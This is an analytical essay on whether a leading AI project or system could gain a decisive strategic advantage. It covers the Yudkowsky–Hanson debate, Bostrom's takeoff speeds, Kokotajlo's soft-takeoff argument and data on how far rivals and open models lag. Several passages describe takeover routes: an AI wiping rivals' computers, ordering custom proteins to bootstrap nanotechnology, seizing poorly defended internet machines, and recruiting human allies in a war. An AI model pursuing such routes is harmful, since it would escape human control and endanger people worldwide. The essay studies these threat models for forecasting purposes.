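The United States had such an interval from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only nuclear power, but it did not use those years to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. In Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and built more while the Soviet Union was off balance. Another doubted this, because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and manufacturing to Germany in 1941 and 1942.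 A third pointed out that a government facing an even chance of destruction would probably refuse the gamble, whereas an AI system without that risk aversion might accept it.

Shulman and Armstrong argued that if an intelligence explosion greatly accelerated progress, a leader in AI could keep its monopoly with much less spending and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its own. They doubted that a lead of one technological generation would be decisive, so their argument depends on the leader getting many generations ahead.

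The leader can turn a small lead into a larger one without winning everything in the first week. Suppose it wipes the rival's computers and sets the rival back six months. Its lead grows from seven days to more than six months, which gives it six more months to prepare its next move. At tenfold growth a month, the gap can exceed a factor of a million if the ceiling is high enough. But the leader must repeat the process with every new project, or gain enough control to prevent new ones.

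A project can lose its lead by being cautious. If it is seven days ahead, for example, one safety check that takes eight days uses up the lead. Yudkowsky noted that a careful project might require its AI system to prove that each change to itself is correct before making it, and he expected this to be a significant handicap against less restrained competitors.

### What the leader could do in a week

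To stop a rival, the leading AI has to affect something outside its own computers. The main route in Yudkowsky's report is biological. Once the system can predict how proteins fold, it orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories and uses them to build something like an improved ribosome, the structure in a living cell that assembles proteins. It then uses these improved structures to make still better tools.

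Yudkowsky chose this route because it avoids slow human-sized factories. He answered the objection about slow experiments partly by arguing that if protein structure prediction turned out to be a purely cognitive problem, molecular nanotechnology (manufacturing that positions individual molecules to build almost any precise structure) would probably follow very soon. In a joking footnote, a superintelligence that took over the world in four days complains that, at its own speed of thought, it waited 20,000 years for its proteins to arrive.

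A seven-day lead leaves time for only two rounds of protein orders, since the fastest laboratories Yudkowsky mentioned could return an order in 72 hours. If the first batch fails, the second is the leader's last chance before the rival reaches the same stage. Somebody also has to receive the proteins and mix them correctly, unless the system has already found a way to automate this.

A leader might manage with less, since breaking into a rival's computers requires no new factories and could be over within hours. But the rival's staff, money and chips would survive, along with any copies of its program that the leader missed. Governments would probably not interfere in time, since Yudkowsky estimated that powerful bureaucracies take weeks or months to react. After that, a leader with no physical power would depend on people to keep supplying its electricity.

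### AlphaFold

The protein step is the part of this scenario that has come closest to being tested. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved structure prediction for single proteins. DeepMind had trained it on about 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had worked out by experiment over the previous half-century. By 2022, the company had released predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins.

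Yudkowsky argued that people extract far too little from the data they already have, and that a better thinker could often do without new experiments. Protein structure prediction confirms this, since biologists had tried to solve it for fifty years before a better algorithm solved much of it from existing measurements.

Molecular nanotechnology did not follow soon after. Six years later, biologists use the predictions to study diseases and look for drugs, but nobody has built a general-purpose molecular factory. Protein design has also improved, and David Baker of the University of Washington received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half for structure prediction. Researchers still make and test their designs in the laboratory, and many fail.

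Predicting a protein's shape is only a small part of designing a molecular machine. A molecular factory needs parts that move, recognise the right materials, join them in the right order and keep working for millions of cycles. AlphaFold 2 mostly predicts a single fixed shape for each protein.

AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that predicting protein structures is not enough to make rapid physical power easy to gain, but it is weak evidence about what a superintelligence could do with the same laboratories. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the system that predicts the structures is already far more intelligent than its makers and can apply that intelligence to every later step. AlphaFold 2 only predicts structures, so people had to attempt the later steps themselves.

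Yudkowsky could also give up the protein route, which he used as an example. He thought a superintelligence would probably find possibilities that nobody had imagined, just as nobody in the nineteenth century imagined molecular nanotechnology. He expected critics to complain that no argument could defeat a thesis resting on unknown methods. The complaint is fair if unknown methods are all that remain. It is reasonable to think that a much cleverer system would surprise us, but that is no reason to expect the surprise within seven days.

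In his sketch of a global takeoff, Yudkowsky supposed that nobody could solve 90 per cent of the protein problem before somebody else had solved 88 per cent. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a larger lead than that, finishing far ahead of every other group in the 2020 prediction contest, but the lead lasted less than a year. In July 2021, Baker's group published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2, and DeepMind published its own method and code at the same time.

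### Bostrom's comparison with past races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared how long a takeoff lasts with how far rivals usually trail the leader. He called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if months to years, and slow if decades. If the leader completes its takeoff in days and the next project is months behind, the leader finishes before any other project has started. If a takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably be going through one at the same time. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

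In past races, the lag between one country and the next ranged from a few weeks to several years. The first five nuclear powers each held their first test three to eight years after the previous one. The United States launched a satellite less than four months after the Soviet Union did. Alan Shepard reached space about three weeks after Yuri Gagarin, although his flight did not go into orbit.

With lags like these, a takeoff of a few days almost always produces one winner. A two-year takeoff would be over before a rival four years behind had begun, but a rival four months behind would be going through its own takeoff for most of that time. Comparing the length of the takeoff with the lag is useful because it doesn't require predicting the exact shape of the growth curve.

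Overlapping takeoffs can still leave a large gap between projects. In the earlier example, two projects three months apart both grew tenfold a month. If each takeoff lasted a year, they would overlap for nine months, and for most of that time the leader would be a thousand times ahead. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expected growth to accelerate after what he called the crossover, the point at which the AI system itself contributes most of its further improvement. He argued that this acceleration would give the front-runner a better chance of a decisive advantage, even in a slower takeoff.

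Grace pointed out in her reading group that before the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world must be improving at a similar speed. The leader can pull away quickly only once its own contribution dominates.

In the same discussion, Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional, partly because AI projects were so small. If a team with a budget of a billion dollars became 1,000 times as productive, it would produce about a trillion dollars of output, which is less than the world spends on its armed forces. If it became 10,000 times as productive, it would still produce only a modest fraction of world output.

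Another participant thought this standard too strict, since a project might only need to control the strongest armies, or could steal what it did not produce. Christiano answered that a company growing that rich was more likely to lose its property to a government than to rob the world successfully. But he described one dangerous exception, in which AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world and a company's share of the world's resources could rise from 0.01 per cent to 90 per cent once everyone had revalued them.

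Members of the group also discussed Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each. The conquests show that a small force can defeat an opponent thousands of times its size, but they are weaker examples of technological advantage because both men had many local allies and European diseases killed a large part of the population. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who joined the discussion years later, replied that an AI system could also recruit allies by advising one side in a human war.

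### Kokotajlo's slow takeoff

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that Christiano was right about the pace of change. Christiano expected something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster, with progress spread over many projects. Kokotajlo still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

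He argued from military history that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade. He imagined Elo ratings for countries and guessed that Germany in 1939 would have been about 400 points above the whole world of 1910, which would give it roughly a 90 per cent chance of winning. If a 30-year lead was enough, three years should be enough when progress is ten times as fast, and about four months when it is a hundred times as fast. Technology companies often have leads of that length.

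Readers first objected to the history. One argued that the Germany of 1939 depended on fuel and steel that the world of 1910 could not have supplied, so its conquest of Europe would have stopped when its tanks ran out of petrol. Kokotajlo thought Germany would have taken western Europe before then and used the industry there. The same reader mentioned Afghanistan, which the United States invaded in 2001. American forces had an overwhelming technical advantage over opponents whose serious weapons mostly dated from a war that ended in 1989, yet the United States suffered a political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was unsure what it implied for AI.

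Other readers objected that a company is not a country, since an aircraft manufacturer sent back 30 years would not find the materials and suppliers it needed. A company is also much smaller. A project spending a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of the world economy, so it would need about 17 doublings to match the rest of the world, while the countries behind the 30-year figure needed only a few. Christiano added that a project hoarding its advances would earn less than those selling theirs and so fall behind. But he agreed that a major world power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated.

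In January 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew his central argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. None of these replies had raised that objection.

He compared the leader and follower to identical cars accelerating along a slip road. If every project kept all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars would grow, but a car that started three seconds ahead would stay three seconds ahead, as in the formulas above. But if 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas came from public research, it would be as if most of its acceleration came from a wind that pushed both cars equally. The distance would then grow only a little, and the lead in time would shrink dramatically.

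For example, suppose researchers around the world find 100 useful ideas a year, and one project is three years ahead, with 300 ideas that nobody else knows. If the world starts finding 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas amount to a lead of less than four months. Kokotajlo's own rule requires a lead of three years at that speed, or 3,000 ideas. The project therefore has a tenth of the lead it needs, just as it did before the acceleration.

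He still thought a decisive advantage was more likely in a slow takeoff than in the Industrial Revolution, because theft and leaks would probably not accelerate as much as research. He also thought that a company making 30 per cent of the important advances at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be far enough ahead to gain one.

The example gives that guess some support if progress is fast enough. To get from 300 private ideas to 3,000, the company must find 2,700 more. If it finds 30 per cent of all new ideas, it will get there when the whole world, including the company, has found 9,000 more. This takes nine years if progress is ten times as fast as before, which is longer than most secrets last. If progress is a hundred times as fast, it takes less than 11 months, provided that none of the 2,700 ideas leaks.

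## Whether rivals could catch up

Companies lose their secrets when staff leave, customers study a product or somebody else publishes the same idea. Countries lose theirs in similar ways, and Yudkowsky raised countries as a problem for his own side of the argument. If knowledge helps people produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most should keep pulling further ahead of the others, but none has done so.

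His explanation was that knowledge crosses borders. When he wrote, China's economy was growing by about 8 per cent a year and Australia's by about 3 per cent, because China could cheaply import knowledge already produced elsewhere. At those growth rates, the ratio of a rich country's income to a poor one's would halve about every 15 years.

Mutations that improved the brains of human ancestors couldn't spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further behind with each one. Yudkowsky thought this wouldn't have happened if the same mutations had kept spreading to other primates.

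The example of China makes catching up look easier than it often is. Many poor countries had access to the same textbooks and machines as China but grew slowly, while China also invested heavily in factories and roads. A follower needs the means to use what it learns, so an AI project with too few chips or engineers may gain little from reading about a rival's method.

### Local and global takeoff

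Yudkowsky sketched two opposite scenarios. In one, AI projects are like separate species. In the other, they are like countries that trade:

| | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | Few | Very many |
| Research | Mostly secret | Mostly sold or published |
| Designs | Too different for systems to exchange improvements | Similar enough to exchange code and learned skills |
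| Main source of progress | The leading system's work on itself, after a breakthrough it hasn't shared | The whole economy of AI systems, along with academic research |
| Large systems | Stay unified and pursue one set of goals | Split into parts with their own goals, because internal communication is too slow |
| Projects that fall behind | The leader can restrict them | They catch up cheaply, and the leaders leave them alone |

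The rows can vary separately. For example, a few secretive companies might use nearly identical designs, so an engineer who changed jobs could carry an improvement from one to another. Or many projects might share everything until one found something too valuable to share.

Even a global takeoff could leave people behind, because AI systems can exchange algorithms but nobody can install a new algorithm in a human brain. Yudkowsky compared humans in this scenario to countries that bar foreign investment and can stay poor while their neighbours grow rich. Evidence that AI projects catch up with one another is therefore not evidence that people would keep up with any of them.

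### Hanson's case for sharing

Hanson's example of a team that tried to improve its own tools was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the results, which included video conferencing, hypertext and the first mouse the public had seen. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. In his collected debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson doubts that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because tools also depend on many small insights.

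Yudkowsky replied that the inventions of Engelbart's team had done little to speed up its next ones, like a bond that pays too little interest to buy many more bonds. This explains Engelbart's failure without requiring progress to come in small pieces, so the case fits both theories.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far ahead the best competitor finishes. The gap tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning one round brings more resources for the next. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, if competitors use common standards, or if they buy from one another, since a winner's gains then also benefit its suppliers. In his view, human ancestors gained a far larger advantage over other animals than early farmers or industrialists gained over other people, because information leaked more easily by the time of farming and industry. This trend,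 though drawn from three cases, is evidence against a single winner.

Hanson expected AI designs to grow more alike as researchers learned what worked, just as engineers settled on a standard kind of car after trying steam and other alternatives. Projects with common standards could then build on one another's work, and a project working alone would struggle to compete. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he made the related argument that the world economy grows steadily because a single innovation is usually tiny compared with the whole economy.

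The two men disagreed most about whether architecture, the basic design of a thinking system, mattered more than content, the many separate things it knows. Hanson thought content mattered much more. In 2011 he said one team could win only if there were many powerful, undiscovered insights into the design of minds, and the first system to use one found more of them faster than all the other teams combined. He did not think fast processors or editable code would favor one team, because every team would have them.

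He also tried to estimate how many insights it would take. He guessed that an AI system would need to double its effectiveness about sixty times to grow from less than one person's ability to more than the world's. Twenty insights that each doubled its effectiveness would make it about a million times as effective, which he thought was nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky expected that a system at a critical point would need to improve only between a hundredfold and a millionfold to reach nanotechnology, which would provide the rest of the growth. Twenty insights would be enough even at the top of his range, so much of this disagreement is about how much a system must improve before it can gain physical power.

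Language models have since supported parts of both positions. Hanson was right that designs would converge, since most leading models are variants of the Transformer. But in 2008 he called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have gained most of their abilities from huge amounts of ordinary text. Yudkowsky expected developers to download a large dataset and train each system on it from scratch, which is close to what they do now.

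The history of training efficiency fits poorly with Hanson's emphasis on small innovations. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the gains they could reconstruct to the Transformer and to a better balance between model size and data. But a big insight gives its finder a lasting lead only if others can't obtain it, and Google and DeepMind published these advances, so rivals could use them too.

### Selling an improvement or keeping it secret

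A project that discovers something useful can often earn more by selling it than by keeping it for its own use. Yudkowsky included this argument in his sketch of a global takeoff, comparing the project to a novelist who sells a book to hundreds of thousands of readers instead of keeping the only copy.

For example, suppose a project accounts for a thousandth of the AI industry and finds a way to cut costs by 1 per cent. If it keeps the method to itself, it saves 0.001 per cent of the industry's costs. If it licenses the method to everyone else for half of what they save, it earns about 0.5 per cent, or 500 times as much.

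Yudkowsky replied that large enough returns on reinvestment reverse this calculation, as in his example of a trick that yields superintelligence in five seconds. A smaller prize can reverse it too. Suppose that keeping the cost-saving method secret gives the project some chance of controlling the whole industry, and that control is worth one year of the industry's costs. Secrecy is then the better choice if the chance is above one in 200.

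This can affect what a company does only if the company recognises what it has found. A discovery that starts an intelligence explosion may at first look much like one that improves next year's product. Investors also expect revenue in the meantime, and a company that stops selling products may no longer be able to afford chips.

AI companies have found a compromise that neither scenario includes. They sell access to a model but keep its parameters and much of the training method secret. This lets them earn money from millions of customers without giving competitors the improvement itself, though competitors can still study the model's answers.

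Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff mainly because he expected high returns. He also pointed to the variety of AI designs in 2013, but he respected Hanson's argument that they would converge. He conceded that open-source chess programs had "undeniably" sped up progress by spreading better algorithms. Hanson's argument and the chess example had made him take a global takeoff considerably more seriously.

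Chess later gave him more reason to do so. In 2020 the chess engine Stockfish adopted a kind of neural network that Yu Nasu had designed for computer shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Because Stockfish is open source, volunteers could fit the network to it and anyone could test the result. A secretive team would have had to discover or import the idea without that help.

### Progress from the wider economy

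Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* argues that a local takeoff requires self-improvement to be fast, and faster than any other route to progress. If an AI system could improve sooner by trading with others, its progress would depend on theirs, even if returns on self-improvement were high. If developers shared or licensed their algorithms, anyone could assemble a leading system whenever it was profitable, and a single winner would be unlikely.

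Hoffman then considers projects that keep their algorithms secret but buy hardware on the open market. A system's ability depends on

X = S^α H^β,

where S is software, H is hardware, and α and β measure how much each contributes. The system can spend its effort on improving its software or on earning money for hardware. The best share to spend on software is α/(α + β). If the two exponents are equal, the system spends half its effort working for money, even if hardware prices fall or its work becomes more valuable.

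If ability equals X, growth is exponential when α + β is 1 and reaches infinity on a definite date when the sum is above 1. Suppose α and β are both 0.6. A system that can buy hardware grows explosively, because the sum is 1.2. A system limited to its original hardware has only the 0.6 for software, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. In this case, the leader can start an intelligence explosion only if other people keep selling it chips.

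This dependence gives the rest of the world some influence over the leader, because suppliers can raise prices, governments can block sales, and rivals can buy the same chips. The influence disappears if the software exponent alone is at least 1, or if the system steals its hardware. Hoffman's model assumes that each system makes all its own software, so it can't be used to estimate how much a project would gain by also buying algorithms.

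### Cheap hardware helps rivals too

If spare hardware already exists when the software arrives, the leader can run many copies of it at once. But rivals can buy the same cheap hardware, and more of them can afford to compete. A computer that costs a billion dollars at first costs about a million after its price has halved ten times. Thousands of organisations could pay that, compared with perhaps a handful of governments and companies at the original price.

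More competitors usually means a smaller gap between first and second. Suppose each project works independently, is equally likely to find the missing program in any month, and would need 20 years on average. The average gap between the first two successes is then 20 years divided by the number of projects still searching after the first succeeds. That is five years with five projects, about ten weeks with a hundred, and about a week with a thousand.

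The conditions that produce a large hardware overhang also tend to produce short leads. Real projects read the same papers and often work on the same idea at the same time, so their searches aren't independent, but this mostly makes leads even shorter. Yudkowsky's seven-day lead is therefore a natural case to consider when hardware is abundant.

The first project could also take the spare hardware before anyone else used it. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky pointed out that one AI system might seize the poorly defended computers on the internet and then defend them against other AI systems. A leader with enough money could instead legally rent every available machine, although this would drive up prices.

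The spare capacity on a modern training cluster helps rivals much less, because the developer controls it. A newcomer still has to pay for its own training run or obtain a finished model. The owners of other large clusters can catch up more easily than a small group with a good idea, so the number of serious competitors may stay low even though hardware is plentiful.

### How far behind are open models?

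Rivals' progress is easiest to follow through open-weight models. Their developers publish the parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the parameters of their leading models private. If the private developers' advantage were growing, open models should fall further behind.

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared open models with the best models of any kind on its Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been significantly better. The time between the two dates averaged four months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If a doubling of software efficiency adds 4.5 points, the estimate Cunningham and colleagues used, the open developers were slightly less than two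 doublings behind.

Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of repeated random samples of the test results. This test is generous because the open model could be slightly worse and still pass. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

An earlier calculation by Epoch AI, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average lag of three months. The increase to four months is too small to show that private developers are pulling further ahead. The lag has also varied a lot. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, the first strong open reasoning model, arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview.

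The reasoning models are a useful test of Yudkowsky's conditions. OpenAI had found a valuable new way to train models. It had not published the details and hid most of the model's reasoning from users, but DeepSeek produced its own version, R1, within four months. R1 didn't match everything OpenAI could do by then, but OpenAI was no longer the only company with the breakthrough.

The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, where the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and at about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. The cyber figure matters especially here because breaking into computers is one way a leader might stop its rivals. A leader could do a good deal of hacking in half a year, but most of today's cyber abilities would become available to others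 fairly soon.

A developer can be only a few months behind and still have a considerably weaker model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. By August, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, thought that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had driven Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

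### The nearest competitors

The developers of open models are usually not the leader's closest rivals. Epoch's scores also show how long each leading model kept its place before a different company released a better one:

| Leading model | Company | Release | Score | Days until another company scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
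| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | More than 84 |

No other developer had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro by 28 May, although OpenAI beat it in April with GPT-5.5. Most of the other leads lasted a few weeks.

These changes of leader are smaller than they look. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.7 points more than GPT-5.3 Codex, and the uncertainty in each score is several points. OpenAI and Google are better described as nearly level for much of this period, with Anthropic close behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 155.3, on the same day that OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.

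The AI industry has some of the features Yudkowsky associated with a local takeoff. Few companies can train the best models, and they keep much of their research secret. But their designs are similar, and an advance by one company hasn't kept the others behind for long.

### Models that companies have not released

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that leading companies sometimes withhold their best models for safety or competitive reasons. It also notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers work harder to improve scores on public tests. Both problems would make the true gap larger than four months.

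Suppose the leader uses each new model internally for three months before releasing it, while a follower releases its models at once. If the follower releases a comparable model four months after the leader does, it is seven months behind. The leader's researchers have had those three extra months to work with the better model.

Outside measurements could mislead when they mattered most. If a company decided that its next model was too valuable to sell, its public score would stop rising, while rivals would keep improving and soon match its last release. The index would then show the lead disappearing while the actual gap grew.

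The figures also come from a period before AI systems did most AI research. A four-month lag is short when development takes years, but in Forethought's median simulation a three-month lead grew into a more than 250-fold gap in software efficiency. The recent record is good evidence that knowledge now spreads quickly between companies, but much weaker evidence that it would spread quickly enough for rivals to catch up if each company's progress became many times faster.

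### Catching up with less computing power

A follower can often reach a given level with much less computing power than the first project to get there. The reduction is sometimes called catch-up efficiency. Epoch's table includes estimates of the computing power used for training, which allow some rough comparisons:

| Earlier model | Later open model | Time between them | Training computation of the later model |
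|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | About a sixth |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 3 months | About an eighth |
| Grok 4 | Kimi K2.5 | Nearly 7 months | About 1/86 |

In each pair, the later model scored higher, though sometimes only slightly. But these pairs are not a random sample, and the first project to reach a score may have used more computing power than it needed. Grok 4 is an extreme case. Epoch calls its estimate for that model speculative, and OpenAI's o3 had reached nearly the same score three months earlier. The comparison also leaves out failed experiments, which may cost more than the final training run.

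Following takes less work than leading, partly because a follower knows that the goal is possible and roughly how somebody reached it, so it can skip many of the failures. But this only helps it get to where the leader used to be. To close the gap, it must also keep up with the leader's new discoveries, and the leader can use any published shortcut too.

### Copying, theft and access to chips

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers, also saves computing power. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them written with the help of R1, to train six smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families, which Alibaba and Meta had designed independently of R1. The smaller models became much better at mathematics and programming.

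One AI model can learn a skill from worked solutions written by another, even if the two store that skill in completely different ways. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that differences in design would stop AI systems from sharing what they learn. Anyone who can buy access to a model can collect its answers, unless its owner detects and stops them. A leading developer can prevent this by not offering its model to the public, but it then gives up the revenue.

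A rival that steals a model's parameters doesn't have to train its own. Meta gave researchers limited access to its first Llama models in February 2023, and the parameters appeared on the open internet about a week later. The leading companies guard their best models more carefully, but if one leaked, any rival with enough computers to run it would catch up to that model.

A rival that catches up by theft may still fall behind again. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. Under these restrictions, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. Kimi K2.5 came out nearly six months after GPT-5, and Epoch estimates that it used about a tenth of the training computation and scored less than 2 points lower.

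A shortage of chips would matter more if AI systems did the research. A rival that stole the leader's model but had only a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many artificial researchers. If the speed of research grows with the square root of the number of researchers (λ = 0.5), the leader would progress about 3.2 times as fast as the rival in the first year. The rival would have to keep stealing newer models to stay close, while the leader used its own AI systems to improve its security.
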